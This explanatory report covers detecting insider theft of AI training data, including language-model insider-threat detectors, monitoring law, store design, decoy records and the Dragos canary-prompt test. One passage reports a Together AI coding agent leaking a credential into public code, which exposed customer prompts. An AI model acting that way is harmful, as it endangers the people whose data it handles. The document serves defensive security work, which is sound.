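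Those eight models all wrongly flagged the same employee, Chris. In the simulation, a malicious colleague called Jax phones Chris to get into Chris's account. Seventeen minutes later, somebody logs in as Chris from an unfamiliar device on a home connection, while Chris's own normal sessions continue that day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 concluded that someone else was using the account. The other eight linked the call to the login but still rated Chris suspicious or a likely threat. One incident in one simulated company can't show how often models wrongly flag people in general. But several recent thefts from AI companies have involved stolen credentials, and in such cases the log shows the victim's name.

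Some teams divide the work among several models. Song, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested an early example, *Audit-LLM*, on CERT and another public dataset. One model split the investigation into steps, a second wrote small programs to summarise logs too long for a model to read, and two more used those programs and debated their conclusions. Alghamdi and colleagues use two models. The first turns every ten log entries into 17 risk indicators, and the second looks for an attack in the sequence. Their best version improved the F1 score on CERT by 11.4 percentage points over the previous leading system. Giving the first model similar past activity by the same user helped mainly when that model was weaker.

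Extra training can make a model too suspicious. In *Can LLM Infer Risk Information From MCP Server System Logs?*, Fu, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested models on artificial logs from servers that supply AI agents with tools. Each risky log had a very similar harmless counterpart. A small model trained to imitate correct answers flagged too many harmless logs. Further training that rewarded correct decisions raised its accuracy to 83%, nine points above the best large model. That is impressive for such similar pairs, but a monitor with the same error rate would misjudge 17,000 of 100,000 sessions a month, too many for it to be useful.

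### What a false alarm costs

If each of the 15,000 false alarms in the first example takes 15 minutes to dismiss, dismissing them all takes 3,750 hours a month, or about 23 full-time investigators. Kantchelian and colleagues warn that analysts who receive too many alerts soon start to ignore them, so the 9 correct alarms may go unread too. Switching between unrelated alerts also tires analysts, which is partly why Facade groups alerts by person.

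The burden on staff depends on whose sessions cause the alarms. If 500 employees account for a tenth of the sessions, each will cause about three false alarms a month on average. Investigators might close most of these without the employee knowing. An inquiry that reaches a manager is more serious, because colleagues may remember the suspicion after the investigator has dropped it.

A high score can also reflect an employee's profile rather than their actions. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied a language model trained on the daily records of innocent CERT employees. The worse the model predicts a day's record, the higher that day's score. Each record includes the employee's actions and a profile, which gives their place in the organisation and simulated personality. When Angdembay compared each insider's guilty days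 with the same person's normal days, the guilty day had the higher score 68% of the time. Scoring only the actions raised this to 85%. The model still used the profile as context, and swapping in another employee's profile raised the score for identical actions.

The explanation attached to an alarm may be unreliable too. Angdembay removed the internal features that were supposed to explain why the model raised an alarm. The model's predictions got worse, but no more so on days with wrongdoing than on normal days, so the features did not specifically represent wrongdoing. An investigator should treat such an explanation as a place to start looking. CERT's guidance likewise separates spotting an anomaly from the inquiry that confirms or refutes it.

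### How closely should an employer watch?

The case for close monitoring is strongest when the store holds other people's secrets, such as customers' private conversations. Those customers have a privacy interest of their own and can't watch the store themselves. Within weeks of its launch, Facade uncovered several malicious events that nobody at Google had suspected. Good logs can also clear an innocent person, as the record of Chris's simultaneous sessions should have done.

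However, monitoring to catch a few thieves affects every honest employee, and it can extend well beyond the data. Flynt's simulation treats a change of tone in workplace messages as a warning sign. Tasha, one of its two guilty employees, is merely disgruntled. She writes passive-aggressive messages, looks at other departments' work tickets and logs in at odd hours, but nothing directly shows her taking data. A verdict against her still counts as correct. Jax, who does steal data, keeps a neutral tone, and two of the ten models detected only Tasha's messages.

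Whistle-blowers are another difficulty. The classifications that Homoliak and colleagues surveyed count them as malicious insiders, although the survey takes no position on whether they are justified. An employee collecting evidence that a company trained on unlawfully obtained records would read a narrow set of files outside their normal work, just as a thief might. European Union law protects many people who report breaches of the law. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. An investigator therefore needs to find out why the person read the files before treating the reads as theft.

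The legal limits on monitoring vary by country. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires an employer to have a lawful basis for monitoring, collect no more data than it needs and tell staff what it is doing. It also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, so firing someone based only on a detector's score would probably be unlawful. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk. In Germany, works councils have a say in technology that can monitor staff.

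In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The Romanian courts had not properly checked whether he knew about the monitoring in advance, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. American employers generally have more freedom to monitor their own systems, though some states, including New York, require written notice.

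Google's restrictions on Facade look like a workable compromise. Facade uses activity on company systems but leaves out personal accounts, private meetings and the contents of files. Google explains the method to its staff and checks that certain groups of employees are not over-represented among the people flagged. The operator of a training store could go further and log only reads of the datasets and where the data went. This would miss an insider who reveals a plan only in messages to a friend, but most detection methods that suit a training store don't need those messages.

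## How can a data store be arranged so that improper reads stand out?

Improper reads are easier to detect when few kinds of reading are legitimate. If engineers may copy datasets wherever they like, an investigator who finds a 10 TB copy has to estimate how unusual it is. The organisation can avoid this by forbidding people to copy full datasets and leaving staging and backups to a few named programs. Then even one full copy made by a person breaks the rule, and the investigator can recognise it without a baseline of normal copying.

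An alarm of this kind doesn't always indicate theft, because people also break rules by mistake or in a hurry. Suppose employees make five careless copies a month and a thief makes one. Then one alarm in six is caused by theft, compared with about one in 17,000 for the statistical detector in the earlier example. The rule also has to suit the work. If researchers need their own copies to do their jobs, they will break it every day, and very few of the alarms will indicate theft.

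### Seven measures

| Measure | Question it helps answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each pipeline stage | Which stage of the work made this read? | Whether an intruder was using the identity |
| Job declarations | Did anyone plan for this job to read these files? | What the job does with the data |
| Query gateway for people | Which records did this person receive? | Reads by administrators who can bypass the gateway |
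| Read quotas | Has this person read more than the work normally needs? | Theft that stays under the quota |
| Second-person approval | Did anyone else know the reason for this exception? | Careless approval, or two people working together |
| Closed workspaces | Did the data leave? | Data hidden in permitted outputs |
| Protected logs | Has anyone changed the log? | Reads that nobody logged |

Improper reads are easier to spot if transfer, cleaning, tokenisation, staging and loading each have their own service account, because reads through a shared account all appear under the same name. The loader, for example, usually needs only the tokenised shards, so even a small request from its account for the original text is suspicious. This check doesn't work for teams that tokenise during training, because their loader has to read the original text. AI agents also need their own identities, each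 linked to the person who started the agent.

A *job declaration* is a short file that describes a job's reads before the job starts. It might list 8,000 of a dataset's 10,000 shards, the seed, the number of workers, the destination and an end date. The scheduler can turn this into a temporary credential that opens only those 8,000 shards. If the job requests any other shard, the store denies the request and raises an alarm. Most of the information is already in the training configuration, so software can write the declaration. If the mixture changes during training, the declaration can set limits for each source, such as 10 to 40% code.

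Thieves who control a job can declare the data they want to steal, so someone else should review unusual declarations, such as one that lists a single customer's records. Reviewing every job would be impractical for teams like Meta's, which run many small experiments, but one declaration could cover a whole project.

A *query gateway* is a program through which people make all their reads. Object stores usually log only which shard was read, but a gateway can log each record it returns, the customer who owns it and the reason the reader gave. It can also limit who can choose records. Annotators, for example, often need only a batch that somebody else has selected, and without a search box they can't look up a particular customer's records.

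Quotas should count distinct records, so that rereading a record costs nothing. With a quota of *q* distinct records a week, a thief using *k* accounts needs at least

weeks = N / (k × q)

to read *N* records. With 500 a week, one account would need 2,000 weeks to read the store of a million support conversations, and ten accounts would need 200. But one account could read all 5,000 conversations of a single customer in ten weeks. A second quota of 50 a week per customer would raise that to 100 weeks.

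Approval by a second person is most useful when someone needs to exceed a quota, as people sometimes will. An approval should specify the data, the amount, the destination and an expiry date, so that investigators can compare it with what the person read. An intruder with one stolen password also has to deceive the approver, though that may not be very hard if the approver gets 50 requests a day.

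A *closed workspace* is a group of machines with no direct route to the outside world. Researchers can train on a full dataset there, but files leave only through an export gate, which checks each one against a list of expected outputs. Copying data between machines inside the workspace is much less worrying, because the owner still controls the data.

Thieves may also try to remove their reads from the log. The organisation can send log entries to a separate account that readers can't change, and link the entries with a hash function H:

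hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the log's i-th entry and hᵢ is the hash stored with it. If someone deletes entry 5, the hash stored with entry 6 no longer matches the one recomputed from the remaining entries. A thief with full control of the log could recompute every later hash, so a second system with different administrators should save the latest hash, say every hour. The thief could then rewrite at most the last hour of entries without causing a mismatch.

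### Decoys that raise an alarm when someone opens them

A *decoy record* is a planted record with no legitimate use, so an attempt to access it, or its later appearance elsewhere, signals a leak. Security staff often call these records canaries. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* applies the idea to model files. It presents detection as a complement to prevention that shortens the time it takes to find and contain an intrusion.

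To catch a bulk download, the owner can add whole decoy shards with ordinary names and sizes. Training jobs open only the shards in their declarations, which never include a decoy, so they raise no false alarms. A program that copies everything in the folder will eventually open a decoy. If 20 decoys are spread evenly among 10,000 shards, a program copying in listing order reaches the first decoy within about 500 shards, or 5% of the dataset. Putting a decoy near the top of the list would catch the program earlier.

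Telling jobs which files to skip would also prevent false alarms, but a thief who obtained that list would know which files to avoid. A list of files to read is safer, although a thief who steals it can still avoid the decoys by copying only the listed files. Backups have to include the decoys, because leaving them out would reveal which files they are. The alarm can ignore reads by the backup account as long as the data goes to the backup store.

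Decoys inside real shards are less useful for raising an alarm, because the loader reads the whole shard, including the decoys. They work better when people open individual records through a gateway, but even then honest readers will open some of them. If 1,000 of a million conversations are decoys, an annotator who reads 1,000 at random each day will open about one decoy a day. The gateway should therefore leave decoys out of assigned batches and keep them in search results.

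The tokenisation program should also remove decoys. Otherwise the model might memorise a fake password and show it to a user, who could then set off the alarm when nothing has been stolen.

### Decoys that provide evidence after a leak

A decoy can also contain something that alerts its owner when a thief uses it, such as a unique web address or a working key to an empty cloud account. The alert comes only after the theft, and only if someone uses the address or key, but it is good evidence that the data reached someone who should not have it. An alarm triggered when the decoy is read comes earlier but is weaker evidence, because the reader may be a curious employee.

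If a thief takes *n* records at random from a store of *N* that contains *m* decoys, the chance of taking at least one decoy is roughly

1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ.

If a thief copies 5,000 conversations at random from a store of a million, the chance of copying at least one decoy is 39% with 100 decoys and 99.3% with 1,000. A thief who wants one customer's records does not choose at random, so the owner should put some decoys among each customer's records. With 200 customers, 1,000 decoys allow five for each, and a thief who copies everything belonging to one customer will get all five.

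Some thieves try stolen keys almost immediately. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes internet-facing decoy servers that offered fake configuration files containing cloud credentials. Over six days, six machines stole 53 credentials and tried to use them on an Amazon AI service within ten seconds of each theft. In each run, the thief's software cycled through 43 to 473 false client names, including those of well-known AI crawlers. The false names made the requests look like they came from many different visitors, but did not hide the use of a decoy key.

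Those thieves were looking for credentials. A rival who wants text for pretraining has no reason to try a key and may delete it when cleaning the data. An invented passage could be better evidence against such a rival, since a model that can complete the passage has probably trained on the stolen data. However, models often fail to memorise a passage that appears only once in their training data, so a failure to complete it would prove little.

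According to Foma (2026), summarising an incident update from the AI coding company Cursor, an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks was exposed on Fireworks' side. The key was read-only, which prevented changes but not copying, and an attacker used it to copy a shared store of coding-agent records, mostly from 2025, that Cursor was allowed to use for training. A small number of the records contained real credentials, affecting less than 0.01% of customers, and the attacker used these to reach other services and then Cursor's internal systems. Such an attacker would probably have tried a decoy credential too, which might have alerted Cursor before the intrusion went further.

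### Dragos's test with two million prompts

Dragos, the security firm mentioned at the start, ran the largest recent test of decoys in AI, with two million prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three breaches of AI providers, theft of prompts, and cases in which providers ignored *Zero Data Retention*, a setting that is supposed to prevent them from storing prompts. The test covered services that answer prompts, not stores of training data.

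According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos sent prompts containing fake secrets from July to November 2026, including working Amazon keys to empty accounts with full logging. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so when somebody used it, Dragos could identify the prompt, the model, the route and the privacy setting.

In the largest breach, Dragos sent one provider a couple of hundred keys, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October. The attacker stole every one. Some were in requests the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If so, a storage setting could not have protected the keys. None of the three providers knew about the breaches until Dragos told them.

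The attackers tried to use the keys, in some cases within hours, which is strong evidence of theft. An opened web address is weaker evidence, since software often opens links automatically. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) mentions a large US provider that opened such an address more than two months after a single request to its search service. That suggests the provider kept the address, but not that anybody stole it.

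One of the opened links is harder to explain innocently. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent the prompt to a Chinese laboratory's model, someone posted the full link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy of the prompt.

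Some companies have since confirmed incidents. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports a case much closer to theft from a training store. Together AI, which runs models for other companies, had saved samples of customers' prompts in a private repository for testing. One of its AI coding agents put a credential for the repository into public code, and an intruder downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers, removed three of those providers and stopped treating 125 of its connections to models as eligible for Zero Data Retention (The Hacker News, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, 2026).

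The test can't show what share of thefts decoys would detect. A thief who copied prompts without using anything in them would not have alerted Dragos. But the owner of a training store has an advantage over Dragos because it can check its own logs. If somebody uses a decoy key from a conversation that only three accounts have read, the investigation can start with those accounts.

### What official and expert guidance asks for

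Official guidance recommends many of these measures, though often to counter other threats. The US NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends classifying data by sensitivity and matching access controls to the classification. It also recommends processing data in secure enclaves, which are isolated environments, and generally classifying an AI system's output at the same level as its input. By that standard, an export gate should apply the same checks to a summary of customers' conversations as to the conversations themselves.

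The three risks that the NSA guidance examines in depth are problems in the data supply chain, maliciously altered data, and *data drift*, a gradual change in the data a system receives. Theft is not one of them, and this affects the advice on monitoring. The guidance recommends an append-only ledger of changes to the data, but the owner of a training store would have to log reads in the same way to detect copying. The guidance lists monitoring for anomalous behaviour under deployment and monitoring for breaches under operation, but it lists neither among the main concerns for collecting data or building a model, when programs read the most training data.

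*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security against theft, matched to increasingly capable attackers. Its recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to the methods and know-how behind AI systems. It lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain this knowledge, including ordinary conversations. Its central principle is compartmentalisation, so that fewer people and machines hold all of the knowledge. Level 3 adds formal data classification, insider-threat programmes and divided networks. Levels 4 and 5 may involve isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel. The report describes what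 a laboratory would probably need to protect a given secret from a given attacker, but does not recommend a level.

The owner of a training dataset can keep the files in one place, as with model weights, but many people need access to the contents, as with know-how. A laboratory could reasonably lock down the complete dataset as tightly as its weights and let curators see samples under looser rules.

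Sherman's Atlantic Council report argues that existing access controls, continuous monitoring and encryption can already handle many risks to AI data, and that new methods should be reserved for threats such as poisoned data. This seems right about the tools, though a standard alarm for large transfers would have to allow for staging. The report also advises developers to "Know Your Supplier" and check that partners protect the data they receive. The Cursor theft supports this advice because the key was exposed on the supplier's side.

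### The cost to research

The main objection to these limits is that they slow research down. Researchers can't always say in advance which records they will need. An engineer whose training run fails at three in the morning may need to open samples when no approver is available. Compartmentalisation also makes it harder to notice that two teams have the same problem.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues largely accept this for strict security. They expect levels 4 and 5 to change how organisations operate, and they expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for know-how than for weights. They think the first two levels impose a minimal burden and level 3 would probably fit within a normal company. They base these judgements on experts' views and published research, not on measurements of lost time.

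To estimate roughly how much time approvals take, suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers who together make 40 requests a month, and each request takes an approver 15 minutes. Approvers then spend ten hours a month on requests. If each request holds up a researcher for four working hours, the laboratory loses up to 160 of about 16,000 research hours, or 1%. If the wait is two working days, the loss is up to 4%. The true loss is probably smaller, since people can usually do other work while they wait, but the calculation leaves out ideas that researchers drop because asking is too much trouble.

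Good design can make the limits less disruptive. A closed workspace lets researchers use a full dataset without asking permission for each job, because the limits apply mainly to taking data out. When a job fails at three in the morning, the gateway could open that job's own samples at once and send the record to a reviewer the next day. This gives up some prevention, because the engineer will have read the samples before the review, but the engineer knows that a colleague will check. If the limits are too awkward, staff may share accounts or keep private copies, which would make theft harder to detect than before.

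### A setup for a mid-sized laboratory

Consider an invented laboratory with 100 researchers, 10 TB of text in 10,000 shards, and a million support conversations divided equally among 200 customers. It uses these rules:

1. Each pipeline stage has its own account, and each job's credential opens only the shards it declared.
2. People read only through a gateway. Without approval, a researcher or support engineer may open 500 distinct conversations a week and 10,000 a year, including at most 50 a week from a customer outside their assigned work.
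3. All work takes place in a closed workspace, and only declared files may leave it.
4. The text includes 20 decoy shards. Each customer's records include five decoy conversations, each containing a fake password and a unique cloud key.
5. Log entries go to a separate account, and another system saves the latest hash every hour.

| Improper read | First alert | What the thief can read before it |
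|---|---|---|
| An engineer tries to copy the text with a personal login | The store refuses a request that bypasses the gateway | Nothing |
| An intruder with the loader's credential copies the whole folder | The store refuses the first undeclared shard | About four shards on average, if the job declared a random 8,000 |
| The same intruder copies only declared shards | The account reads more data than the training steps can explain | The allowance for early and repeated reads |
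| A support engineer collects another customer's conversations | The engineer requests a 51st conversation in one week | 50 conversations |
| A researcher searches for conversations that contain passwords | The researcher opens a decoy | About nine real conversations, if a tenth of the results are decoys |
| A researcher reads 500 unrelated conversations every week | The researcher reaches the yearly limit | 10,000 conversations over 20 weeks |
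| An approved job saves an extra copy and tries to send it out | The export gate refuses an undeclared file | Everything the job read, though it stays in the workspace |
| A thief steals a supplier's copy of the conversations | The thief tries a decoy key | Everything the supplier held |
| A thief deletes entries from the log | The next comparison with a saved hash fails | Depends on the earlier reads |

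The laboratory needs to adjust the limits because small weekly reads add up. A support engineer who takes 50 conversations a week from one customer never exceeds the weekly limit, but will have 2,600 after a year, more than half of that customer's records. A yearly limit of 200 per customer would stop the engineer after four weeks, with 4% of the records. It would also restrict honest colleagues who cover a long absence, so the laboratory would have to assign them to the customer first.
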